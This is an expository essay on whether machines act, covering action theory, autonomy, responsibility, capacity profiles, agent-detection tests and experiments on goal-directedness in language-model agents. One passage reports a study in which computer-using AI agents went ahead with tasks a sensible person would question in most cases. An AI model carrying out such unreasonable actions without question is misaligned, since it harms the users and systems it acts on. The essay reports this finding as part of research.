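# What it means for an autonomous system to act: capacities, extended agency and responsibility

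## What it is to act, to be autonomous and to be responsible

An agent is anything that has the capacity to act, and agency is that capacity or its exercise. Philosophers developed most of the theory of agency with adult humans in mind. Engineers use the same words for machines and programs that carry out tasks without a person directing each step. Journalists, lawyers and ordinary speakers say that a program bought a ticket, a car decided to brake, or software attacked someone. Whether such sentences are literally true depends on what acting involves. The answer also bears on who should be held responsible when something goes wrong.

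An alarm clock that rings at seven in the morning and a woman who calls up the stairs at the same time that it is time to go both get the family moving. The woman calls because she wants everyone to catch a train and believes it leaves at half past. She would have kept quiet if she had seen the children at the door in their coats, and she can explain why she called. The clock rings because its mechanism reached a setting, and it would ring just the same in an empty house. If the woman misreads her watch and calls an hour early, she has made a mistake, whereas if the clock rings an hour early, it has a fault or somebody set it badly.

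Philosophers of action try to state exactly what the call has that the ringing lacks. They usually begin with the contrast between what a person does and what merely happens to her. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), compares raising a hand in greeting with a hand that rises because a magnetic pulse has stimulated the brain, and an ordinary kick with the reflex kick of the knee. In these cases we already assume that the person is an agent, and the only question is which of her movements are actions. Wong points out that with a clock or a computer, we first have to settle whether it can act at all.

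### The standard account of action

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe identified intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. Her best-known example is a man who moves his arm up and down to operate a pump, operates the pump to supply a house with water, and supplies the water, which is poisoned, to kill the people who live there. Each answer to "Why?" gives a further description of what he is doing, and he acts intentionally under each of them. If he answered one of the questions with "I was not aware I was doing that", he would not be acting intentionally under that description, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry explains.

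In *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection of papers first published from 1963 on, Davidson (2001) turns the point about descriptions into a general test for action. He considers three ways of spilling coffee. I may intentionally empty the cup, knowing it holds coffee. I may intentionally empty it thinking it holds tea, in which case spilling the coffee is my action, although I did not spill the coffee intentionally. Or you may jog my hand, in which case the spilling is not my action. The second case differs from the third because I was doing something intentionally, namely emptying the cup. Davidson concludes that a person is the agent of an event if and only if there is some description of what he did under which he did it intentionally. If a naval officer torpedoes and sinks the *Bismarck*, thinking it is the *Tirpitz*, sinking the *Bismarck* is still his action.

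The test also explains why mistakes are actions. Someone who miscalculates a sum is still calculating, with the aim of getting it right. The woman who calls up the stairs an hour early passes the test for the same reason. The clock fails it, unless the clock does something intentionally.

Anscombe relied on the agent's own knowledge of what she is doing, whereas Davidson brought in causes. Suppose that Larry goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut and believes that Gus will give him one. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either desire, together with its belief, would make the visit reasonable, but suppose he went only for the haircut. According to Davidson, the haircut was his reason because that desire and belief caused him to go, and the other pair did not. Some philosophers have tried to explain the difference without causes, for instance by asking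 whether Larry would still have gone if Gus had stopped cutting hair, but nobody has found it easy.

With this addition, the standard account in outline is that behaviour is action if it is intentional under some description, and it is intentional under a description if a desire and a belief that make it reasonable under that description caused it in the right way. Many later philosophers add intentions to the list of causes. Michael Bratman, who did the most to bring about this change, argued that desires do not settle what a person will do. A person may want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can clean them, yet not go to a dentist until she forms the intention to go.

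### The climber and the coasting driver

The words "in the right way" matter a good deal, as Davidson showed with the example of a climber who is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire and belief would make letting go reasonable, and they cause him to let go, but he does not choose to let go or do so intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

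In the climber's case the causal chain goes wrong inside the agent, but it can also go wrong outside him. Suppose a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The shooting is an action, but it seems wrong to say that the man killed his enemy intentionally. Requiring that events roughly follow the agent's plan handles this case fairly well. The climber's case is harder, and Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action if they are to be the reasons for it.

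Others have been more optimistic. Alfred Mele proposed that forming the intention must cause the movement directly, with no attack of nerves in between. Other philosophers require that the movement be sensitive to circumstances. A climber who lets go on purpose would open his hands differently if the rope were sticky, and would try something else if he found a safety latch fastening the rope to his hips. The unnerved climber's hands would slip regardless. None of these proposals has won general agreement.

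Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, thinks the repairs miss the point. He argues that the climber example persuades us because the climber has lost control, and that if control is necessary for action, we cannot determine whether a movement was an action solely from what came before it. He grants that this does not quite refute the causal account, since its defenders might find another way to accommodate our intuitions about control.

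The alternative he favours comes from Harry Frankfurt's paper "The Problem of Action" (1978). For Frankfurt, what matters is whether the person guides the movement while it is happening. Di Nucci's *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* quotes his central example, in which a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone is content with its speed and direction and never touches the controls. The car still moves under his guidance, because he is ready to intervene if necessary and is in a position to do so. The climber is not in a position to intervene in what his own hands do.

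Frankfurt distinguishes behaviour that the agent guides from behaviour that is merely purposive. Behaviour is purposive when its course can adjust to compensate for interference. A person's pupils widen purposively as the light fades, but Carter notes in explaining Frankfurt's view that this is not an action, because a mechanism in the person guides the movement and the person does not.

The guidance account is difficult to apply to machines. A thermostat and a ship's autopilot both compensate for interference, so both behave purposively. To count the compensation as an action, one would have to show that the device, rather than some mechanism inside it, guides the compensation. But if the device is little more than that mechanism, it is hard to see what the difference could be. The theory is unfinished even for human beings. Di Nucci leaves it for later work to show that guidance is sufficient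 for action, and *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021), a critical review, argues that the existing versions are problematic and that Anscombe's approach does better.

The standard account leaves a similar doubt. Wong gives the example of an artificial system that produces one output through learning and another through a glitch in a circuit. The contrast is clear and looks like the one between the deliberate kick and the reflex, but Wong adds that it does not yet show that the system is active in any substantial way when it produces the learned output.

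### Causal, intentional and moral agency

In the broadest sense, an agent is anything that makes a difference to what happens, such as a volcano that destroys a village or detergent that removes a stain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry observes that agency in this sense is virtually everywhere. We will call this causal agency, and the alarm clock plainly has it. Some philosophers think the standard account gives it too little attention. Alvarez and Hyman, in *Agents and Their Actions* (1998), hold that there are inanimate agents and that some human actions are not intentional under any description.

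Intentional agency is acting from states such as beliefs, goals and intentions. The woman on the stairs has it. A cat stalking a bird seems to have it too, although Davidson denied this because he thought only creatures with language could have beliefs. Others credit animals with beliefs and goals wherever that best explains how the animals behave.

For machines, the dispute is about what it takes to have a goal. Someone playing against a chess program predicts its moves by supposing that it wants to protect its queen. Daniel Dennett holds that we can appropriately ascribe beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour successfully, and on that view there is no obvious obstacle to intentional agency in artificial systems. Realists about the mind reply that the program must have internal states that really represent the queen and the threat to it, and that successful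 prediction alone does not show that it has them. They could agree with Dennett about every move the program will make and still disagree with him about whether it wants anything.

Some accounts of agency do not require mental states. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues describe a "minimal agency" that even bacteria have, since bacteria regulate their exchanges with their surroundings to keep themselves alive. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to have a metabolism, and so conclude that present artificial systems lack even minimal agency. The kinds of agency therefore cannot be placed in a single order from lesser to greater, because a computer program could lack minimal agency and still have beliefs and goals by Dennett's standard.

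A moral agent is one whose acts can be right or wrong. A three-year-old who pulls at the tablecloth to get at the cake acts intentionally, but her parents don't usually think she has done wrong, as they would if her uncle did the same. Philosophers disagree about whether a moral agent must also be open to blame. Some would call an act wrong even when it makes no sense to blame the person or thing that did it.

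### Two meanings of autonomy

In computer science, "autonomy" usually means the ability of a robot or program to carry out complex tasks in unpredictable surroundings for an extended time without human intervention, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) explains. We can call this "operational autonomy". A robotic vacuum cleaner that maps the living room and starts up whenever dust has gathered has a modest amount of it.

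Philosophers have generally used "autonomy" to mean self-government, which involves setting one's own ends or at least endorsing them. A robot vacuum cleaner is not autonomous in this sense, because it neither chooses nor endorses the goal of clean floors. Frankfurt tied self-government to second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to be moved by that craving. If she resists it, she acts on the desire she identifies with. Bratman prefers to speak of policies about what to count as a reason, such as giving one's anger no weight when answering letters.

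The two meanings of "autonomous" are easy to confuse. Suppose someone argues, "The taxi is autonomous. Autonomous beings choose their own ends. So the taxi chose to take that passenger to the airport, and the taxi should answer for it." The first sentence is true if it means that nobody was steering, but the second is true only of beings that govern themselves. The conclusion does not follow, because the word changes meaning between the two sentences. Few people would argue this openly, but readers may draw the same inference from a headline about an "autonomous" machine that "decided" to do something.

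In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a 2025 working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton use "autonomous" in the operational sense: a system is autonomous to the extent that it represents, plans, learns and so on without external control or intervention. For now, they say, human beings specify most of the goals. The passenger in a self-driving vehicle names the destination, and the vehicle works out the sub-goals and the route. Their example of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, shows how independent a system can be in working out the means to a goal. Its developers reported that its play improved as they removed human input, and it made entirely new moves. But it did not choose whether to play chess. Chai and Railton do not think that this division of labour is permanent or essential to agency, since animals and people revise their final goals as well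 as their plans.

### Four ways of being responsible

Suppose a washing machine hose bursts and floods the flat below. The hose is causally responsible for the damage, but nobody would blame it. The caretaker has role responsibility for the hoses because it is his job to check them, even before one bursts. If he saw the crack and did not bother to replace the hose, he is also morally responsible, and the neighbours may fairly blame him. Legal liability is a separate matter that depends on local law. The landlord may have to pay for the neighbours' ceiling even though she was abroad and had never heard of the crack.

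Most philosophical accounts of moral responsibility include three conditions. The person must have had some control over the outcome, must have been able to know what her conduct might lead to, and must have acted freely. The third condition is why we excuse a bank clerk who hands over money at gunpoint. Philosophers have long disputed what freedom requires beyond the absence of coercion, but control and knowledge cause more difficulty in practice once computers are involved.

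The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, illustrates the problems of both control and knowledge. Over two years in the 1980s it gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to the deaths of three of them. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner investigated the accidents and found software errors, poor testing, a bad interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and a feeble response to the early reports. Any one of these alone might have done little harm, so it is hard to say that a particular person controlled the outcome. Writers on technology call this the problem of many hands. As for knowledge, one operator testified that she had grown used to the machine's cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She tended to ignore them and so failed to notice when the machine was set to give an overdose.

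Not knowing is only sometimes an excuse. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention* page gives the example of a boy who intentionally throws a baseball and thereby breaks a window. Before holding him responsible, we ask whether he knew, or should have known, that "breaking a window" would be a true description of what he was doing. What people should know changes over time. An early experimenter released a self-copying program, a "worm", on the internet, and it multiplied much faster than he had expected. The computer scientist Batya Friedman asked whether he had been negligent, given how little experience anyone then had of such programs. People would not accept the same excuse from a programmer today. Newer systems may cause harms for which nobody meets the conditions of control and knowledge, a possibility philosophers call a "responsibility gap".

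### What to ask of a case

Suppose, lastly, that the woman on the stairs had set the alarm the night before in order to wake the family. Then she woke them by setting the clock. In a similar example from Davidson, someone flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. On his view these are all descriptions of a single action, and such descriptions can include the action's effects. Joel Feinberg called this the accordion effect. Much talk about what software does may likewise be only a short way of saying what somebody did by starting it.

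Whenever a machine appears to have acted, it helps to ask three questions. The first is **what system acts**, which might be the machine, a person using it, several people and devices together, or an organisation. The second is **which capacities that system has**: whether it merely makes a difference to events, has goals, or can do wrong, and whether it sets any of its own ends. The third is **who is responsible for the outcome**, and in which sense of responsibility. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, when a dog bites a postman, the dog acts, very likely with some purpose of its own, but in many places the owner pays.

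## From a motion-sensing light to a language-model agent: the capacities needed to act

A porch light with a motion sensor and a program that books a week's travel both run without a person operating them. Most people would say that the program did something, but would hesitate to say so of the light. Philosophers and computer scientists have tried to identify the capacities that account for this difference, and some have devised tests for them. Wong sorts this research into two approaches. The architectural approach starts from creatures that clearly act and asks what in their make-up enables them to. The behavioural approach starts from an unfamiliar system that the researcher cannot look inside, and judges it by what it does.

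### Five machines and what each lacks

Chai and Railton list seven capacities. An agent can represent its surroundings, its own state and the things it could do (representation). It has goals, or can acquire them, and spends energy or thought on reaching them (goal-directedness). It can estimate how good the results of each available behaviour would be (expectation), choose and start one on that basis (decision-making), and carry out a series of steps while keeping track of its progress (planning and self-monitoring). It can notice when results differ from what it expected and adjust (learning). It can do all this more or less without outside control (autonomy). Each capacity comes in degrees, so Chai and Railton describe a system by its profile across all seven.

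A motion-sensing light has almost none of the capacities on this list. It comes on when anything warm moves in front of it, whether a guest or a fox. Chai and Railton group such lights with single nerve cells, which start one of a fixed set of responses when stimulated. Showing guests the step is the householder's purpose, not the light's. The light cannot register that it lit the path for a fox, so it cannot treat that as a failure.

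A thermostat has a target temperature. It compares the temperature of the room with the target, switches the heating on when the room is too cold, and then measures the result. But it has no model of what heating does. If an electrician connected it to a cooling unit by mistake, it would keep the unit running while the room got colder.

A robot vacuum does have a small model, its map of the room. Chai and Railton see little reason not to call it an agent, provided we remember how limited its capacities are. They compare it with the larva of a sponge, which has only the beginnings of a nervous system but can swim towards light, avoid threats and find a place on the reef to settle. A speck of dust might follow the same path across the floor as the vacuum, but only because draughts blew it. The vacuum cannot weigh one consideration against another, so it will not put off cleaning because a baby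 has just fallen asleep, unless somebody has programmed it to.

AlphaZero weighs alternatives at every move by searching through possible continuations, estimating the likely results of positions and picking the move that comes out best. During training, it revised its estimates when games against itself turned out differently. It cannot find out anything beyond the state of the board, for example that its opponent is a child who would love to win.

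A language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. Engineers turn one into an agent by connecting it to other software in a loop. A user types in a task, such as booking a train to Lyon that arrives before noon. The model produces a plan and a first step, perhaps a search. The software runs the search and adds the result to the text, and the model then produces the next step. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished. Such a system can represent almost anything that people write about, and it can send messages and spend money.

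Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, points out that most of these systems still do not judge for themselves whether anything needs doing now. A request, an event or a schedule starts them, and they then work out what to do and how. In most, the trained model also stays the same while they work, so what they learn is lost afterwards unless the software saves it.

Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes five dimensions of agency: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the surrounding world, long-term planning and acting for reasons. A system's levels on these dimensions make up its agency profile. The table below applies Chai and Railton's seven capacities to the five machines and adds direct impact and acting for reasons from Dung's list. The table and its entries are this report's own, not Dung's or Chai and Railton's.

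| Capacity | Motion-sensing light | Thermostat | Robot vacuum | AlphaZero | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Movement only | Temperature and setting | Map of the room, dust | The whole board | Very broad |
| Goal-directedness | None | One fixed target | Clean floor | Winning the game | Whatever task it receives |
| Expectation | None | None | Slight | High, within the game | Moderate, uneven |
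| Decision-making | None | Minimal | Low | High, within the game | High |
| Planning and self-monitoring | None | None | Low | High, within the game | Moderate to high |
| Learning | None | None | Layout of the room | Extensive, in training | Extensive in training, limited in use |
| Autonomy | Runs alone, with little to exercise | Runs alone, with little to exercise | Moderate | High, within the game | Moderate to high |
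| Direct impact | One lamp | One heating system | Floors | None outside the game | Wide, depending on its tools |
| Acting for reasons | No | No | Doubtful | Arguable | Disputed |

The columns do not form a single scale. AlphaZero looks further ahead than the vacuum, but the vacuum can physically affect its surroundings, for example by knocking over a vase. Classifying each system only as "agent" or "not an agent" would hide such differences, which is the best argument for using profiles.

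van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, nevertheless insist on a threshold. People treat a thing differently once they take it for an agent. The owner of a cat that likes pushing things off tables stops leaving mugs on tables, because what the cat does next is up to the cat. We may rely on a machine, but we do not trust it in the way we trust a colleague. In their view a system can have several agent-like qualities and still fall short of being an agent, and a profile alone does not tell us where the line runs.

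### Minimal agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency*, set three conditions for the minimal agency that bacteria have and present machines lack. A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three. It keeps itself distinct from its surroundings by its own activity, such as building and repairing its membrane (individuality). It is the active source of its movement when it swims, but not when the current carries it (interactional asymmetry). It also regulates its swimming by a norm, since sugar is good for it and poison is bad (normativity). The norm comes from the bacterium's own situation, because it falls apart without food.

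Barandiaran and colleagues use very simple cells as their model, but they do not restrict agency to living things. Anything would qualify as an agent if its organisation adaptively regulated its interactions with its surroundings and thereby helped to sustain itself. A robot vacuum that returns to its dock when its battery runs low looks a little like this. But a factory made its casing and motor, and they would remain intact if it never charged again, so the vacuum does not depend on recharging to continue to exist.

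Some engineers have tried to supply the missing conditions. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes a software agent whose individuality comes from a persistent cryptographic key pair that identifies it. The paper concedes that the agent still lacks normativity. A rule that shuts the agent down in certain circumstances does not provide normativity if someone else built it in, because the agent itself would have to produce the organisation whose survival sets the norm.

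The researcher Clémence Bergerot applied similar conditions to reinforcement learning, the method behind AlphaZero, in which a program adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to gain more of a numerical reward. She spoke at a symposium in May 2026, which Facal (2026) describes in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*. Bergerot found rudiments of all three conditions in such programs. The programs influence their environment and pursue reward, but their designers choose the reward and set the boundary between program and environment.

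### The intentional stance and acting for reasons

Dennett asks much less of a machine. He distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of nature and what we know about how it is built. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as designed, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the time we set. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, as when a chess player assumes that a chess program wants to protect its queen.

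*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) uses three examples to show when the intentional stance is useful. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat can be described about equally simply by a rule, "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating", or by a goal, "keep the room near the setting". The policy network in the Go program AlphaGo plays well by reacting to the position, without looking ahead. A mechanical description of that network is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a good deal.

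The intentional stance leaves open whether anything in the machine corresponds to the want we attribute to it. In "Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency" (2024), the philosopher Patrick Butlin looks for agency in how the machine works. He argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. He thinks that those that also use a model of their environment to search ahead can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

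Two chess programs that both move a rook can show why searching ahead matters. The first follows a stored rule for moving the rook in positions like this. The second represents several moves and their consequences, and moves the rook because it finds that doing so leads to mate. If it had represented different consequences, it would have moved something else. This is close to Davidson's point about the trip to the barber.

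A critic may object that nothing can have a reason unless it understands what it is doing. Wong traces this objection to John Searle, who denied that computers understand anything. Wong also notes a possible reply, that there may be primitive kinds of action, such as those of simple animals, that require neither reasons nor a mind. That reply would support the claim that a robot vacuum acts, but it would not show that AlphaZero acts for reasons.

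### Is the triangle going somewhere?

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. Their observer watches a triangle move around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. One family of hypotheses treats the triangle as a device, with a table that fixes its next move from its last move and whatever is directly in front of it. There are more than a hundred trillion such tables. The other family treats it as an agent that heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some rate of error. The observer starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

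P(agent | path) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed path averaged over the goal-seeking hypotheses, and D is the same average for the mechanical ones.

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favored the mechanical description by hundreds of millions to one, but they favored the goal-seeking description by about 940 to one when it went straight to the magenta balloon. On another run, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. The odds still strongly favored the goal-seeking description because the balloon was so hard to reach.

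In a further trial, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. If the observer considered only agents that never change their goals, the device description fitted better. If the observer also considered agents that occasionally change their goals, the goal-seeking description fitted much better. Whether the triangle counts as an agent therefore depends partly on which kinds of agent the observer considers, which is why Orseau and colleagues call their definition relative.

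*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) raises a different problem, which is that the test depends only on what a system actually does. If a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, "It is trying to stop the water" describes its behaviour perfectly, but the rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

### The mouse on the ice

Kenton and colleagues propose instead that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. Their example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can step left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1.

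If the mouse steps right, it can get the cheese in two ways. It may arrive on the right and find the cheese there, or slip to the left and happen to find it there:

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If it steps left, the chance is:

0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

So a mouse that wants cheese steps right. Suppose the experimenter instead usually puts the cheese on the left, leaving a probability of only 0.1 that it is on the right. The chances of getting the cheese by stepping left and by stepping right then swap, and once the mouse has learned of the change over repeated trials, it steps left. Now suppose the cheese is usually on the right, as before, but the ice is so slippery that the mouse reaches the side it aims for only a quarter of the time. Stepping left then gives it a 70 per cent chance of getting the cheese, so a mouse that has learned this steps left in order to slide right. A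 clockwork mouse that always steps right would look like a cheese-seeker in the original set-up, but not in either of these.

The method can also separate ends from means. If the experimenter changes the setup so that the mouse's final position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is. This shows that it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

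By this test, an existing thermostat is not an agent, because it would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They make a similar point about reinforcement learning, where the training process adapts to a change in the effects of actions but the finished program usually does not. In their view, much of the goal-directedness of simple agents often comes from the process that made them.

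A language-model agent is harder to classify. Its trained model stays fixed, like any other finished program. But if someone tells it in its instructions that the "archive" and "delete" buttons have switched functions, a capable agent will usually press the button that now does what it intends. It has adapted to a change in what its actions do without retraining, so it seems to pass the test as worded, at least for changes that someone can tell it about.

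Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right agents only under certain assumptions, one of which is that every agent always makes the best available choice. They also show that when a human and a robot have exactly the same goal, the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent. They regard this as an error and hope to correct it.

### Does agency depend on who is looking?

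The result of the mouse test also depends on which variables the researcher includes. If the model leaves out the cheese, the mouse will seem to care about its position as an end in itself. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend this point to agency in general. They take four conditions, largely from Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to what it encounters. They argue that whether a system meets any of these conditions depends on a choice that somebody has to make beforehand.

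The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, where whether it makes sense to count the stick as part of the person depends on the activity. Similarly, whether something is the source of its own action depends on which causes one includes. Goals are a bigger problem, because one can find a goal for anything. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could be said to have the goal of doing so. Mathematically, any behaviour is perfectly rational for an agent that values every outcome equally. Whether a program that follows one fixed rule adapts depends on whether any change in its output counts as adaptation or only a change in the rule.

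Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that this makes agency a property of someone's perspective instead of a property of the system. They instead classify systems by how they process information. Systems in the lowest class react to each input. Those in the middle class have a memory, so earlier inputs affect the response, but they combine inputs in a fixed way. In the third class, what a system has done changes how it combines inputs. Kagan and colleagues hold that belonging to this third class is necessary for agency but not sufficient. They put on/off thermostats in the lowest class and "bang-bang" thermostats in the middle one, although engineers use "bang-bang" to mean much the same thing as on/off. This suggests that choices of description are hard to avoid.

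Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which goes further than their argument supports. They give no formal proof, and they themselves suggest that some frames may predict or explain more than others. People often have good reasons for drawing a boundary in one place rather than another. A tenant who wants to know why the room is cold looks at the thermostat and the boiler, while someone investigating why a whole batch of thermostats failed includes the factory. Once the boundary and the variables are fixed, it is a matter of fact whether the mouse changes direction when the cheese moves.

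### Measuring goals in language models

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, combined Wong's two approaches. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, text mazes in which it had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The mazes ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to dense walls. The model chose the best move less often as the mazes grew larger and more crowded.

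That alone could mean either that the model was not really pursuing the goal or that it was not very good at mazes. Arghal and colleagues report that Everitt and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem by measuring goal-directedness relative to a model's abilities, and found that goal-directedness differs from performance. Arghal's team changed the mazes without making them harder, by reflecting them, rotating them, and swapping the start with the goal. The model did about equally well each time, so its success did not depend on incidental features of the layout.

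The most telling trials involved a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress from the many games described in its training text.

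They also trained a second, much smaller network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity, and it identified around 70 per cent of the squares correctly. The reconstructed map was blurry about walls but usually had the model and the goal in roughly the right places. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right according to this map, so many of the model's mistakes seem to be attempts to reach the goal using an inaccurate map.

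The researchers could also predict the model's next move from its internal activity about two thirds of the time after it had reasoned about the maze, compared with 41.5 per cent before. Guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time. They could not establish that the map guides the moves. Altering the activity in a single layer of the network did not change behaviour; only altering all the layers at once did.

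Other experiments suggest that language-model agents can pursue goals too readily. *Just Do It!? (2025)* tested agents that operate a computer on tasks a sensible person would question, such as setting aside 20,000 gigabytes of disk space for a purpose that normally takes a few. The models, all from 2025 or earlier, were inclined to go ahead anyway in 80.8 per cent of cases on average. The most cautious, Claude Opus 4, was inclined to do so in 63.3 per cent of cases but completed the task in only 38.9 per cent.

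Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose measuring "empowerment", which is roughly how much a system's choice of action affects what it can expect to observe next. They use it to distinguish simulated agents with zero, intermediate and high agency in a T-shaped maze containing cheese and an electric shock. Commenting on empowerment in general, Bergerot says that it measures control and shifts attention away from goals. A person with every option open and no wish to take any of them would score very high.

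### The sceptics' case

Facal reports that Anandi Hattiangadi, a philosopher at Stockholm University, told the symposium that current language models are not agents in any meaningful sense. In her view, they have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and they reproduce statistical patterns in what people have written. People naturally interpret behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires, but similar behaviour does not show that the underlying capacities are the same.

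The way language models learn strengthens this argument. When a colleague writes "I really want to finish this today", we have some reason to think she wants to finish it. A model trained to continue text written by people will produce the same sentence in similar contexts, whether or not it wants anything. The sentence is therefore very weak evidence that the model wants to finish, and it would be no stronger coming from a better model that used it more aptly. Hattiangadi also doubts that greater intelligence would automatically bring agency. She thinks the more immediate danger is that people will treat these systems as agents and trust them when they should not.

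*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the three conditions of minimal agency to language models, and its objection does not depend on beliefs and desires. A model lacks individuality because it is not the product of its own activity, which does not even directly affect it. It does not generate its own norms or goals. It also partly fails the condition of asymmetry, because it does not start and sustain its exchanges with the world. Barandiaran and Almendros call ChatGPT "a library-that-talks". They do not mean this as a dismissal, since they think such a library can carry out tasks with a built-in purpose and greatly change how people act.

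This objection rests on the idea that nothing matters to a system that does not maintain itself. If a language-model agent books the wrong train, the traveller misses her meeting, but the program is no worse off. An engineer could program it to shut down after three wrong bookings, but shutting down would matter to it only if continuing to run already did. Barandiaran concluded at the 2026 symposium that present AI may be intelligence without agency.

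A third complaint is that the system's goals come from outside it. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, a philosopher at McGill University, argued at the symposium that agency involves interacting with one's surroundings, adapting to them, and pursuing one's own ends. Current AI agents do the first two, but somebody else assigns their goals. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil similarly argue that it is not up to the Mars rover whether or how to explore. Even an agent skilled enough to book the whole journey, including hotels, would still be pursuing a goal that someone else had assigned.

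### Replies

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, warned the symposium against holding AI to stricter standards than people. Biology, upbringing and other outside influences shape human beings too. For example, nobody chooses to like sweet things, and few people choose their first language.

An external goal is a reason to deny that a machine governs itself, but not, on its own, a reason to deny that it acts. A critic can point out that being shaped is different from being assigned a task. A daughter raised to take over the family bakery may come to hate baking and leave, while a language-model agent told to sell bread will do so, and will sell shoes instead if the instruction changes. This difference is real, but it concerns self-government. A courier does not choose the parcel or the address, but she still delivers the parcel intentionally. By Davidson's test she acts, because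 she does something intentionally under some description, no matter who thought of it first.

The critic might add that the courier takes on the errand because she wants her wages, whereas the program has no wants. That may be true, but this is now Hattiangadi's objection, or Barandiaran's, and no longer concerns where goals come from.

Sebo also thinks it unhelpful to ask whether AI systems are "really" agents, and he separates three levels of agency. Minimal agency involves goal-directed behaviour, interaction with an environment and some ability to adapt independently. Intentional agency adds beliefs, desires and intentions. Rational agency adds the ability to reflect on one's beliefs and desires and revise them in response to reasons. A robot vacuum could plausibly be a minimal agent in Sebo's sense, though not in Barandiaran's, because Sebo does not require it to maintain itself. Hattiangadi's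 argument is about intentional agency, so she could consistently accept that the vacuum is a minimal agent in Sebo's sense.

At that level, the maze experiments provide some evidence of belief. Hattiangadi is right that fluent talk is weak evidence, but Arghal and colleagues found an internal map that roughly tracked the maze and fitted many of the model's moves, including mistaken ones. That is at least something like a belief, so the flat claim that language models have no beliefs looks too strong. The evidence for desires is weaker, because the goal came from the prompt and a useless key could distract the model from it. Nobody has yet shown that the map causes the moves, and a realist about the mind could reasonably wait for that evidence before speaking of belief at all.

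Experiments with mazes cannot answer Barandiaran's objection, because they could not show that anything matters to the model. One can grant that nothing does and still ask why acting should require it. Dominic Martin, who teaches ethics at the Université du Québec à Montréal, suggested to the symposium that an agent needs only to represent the world, have goals or preferences, and be able to act in light of both. The participants did not settle whether agency needs a body or a life to preserve. Perhaps the answer should depend on why we are asking. Whether anything matters to a program is important if we want to know whether switching it off could harm it. Kenton's test is more useful for deciding whether to give the program access to a bank account.

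Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil propose a threshold for agency under which a system's actions and goals must depend on what it has learned and achieved, the actions it can take and its environment, and must change these in turn. The system need not be alive or conscious. In 2024 they judged that language models were not yet agents, but that adding a lasting memory and a set of tools might help them become agents. Many language-model agents now have both, so they come closer to this threshold than the systems van Lier and Muñoz-Gil examined.

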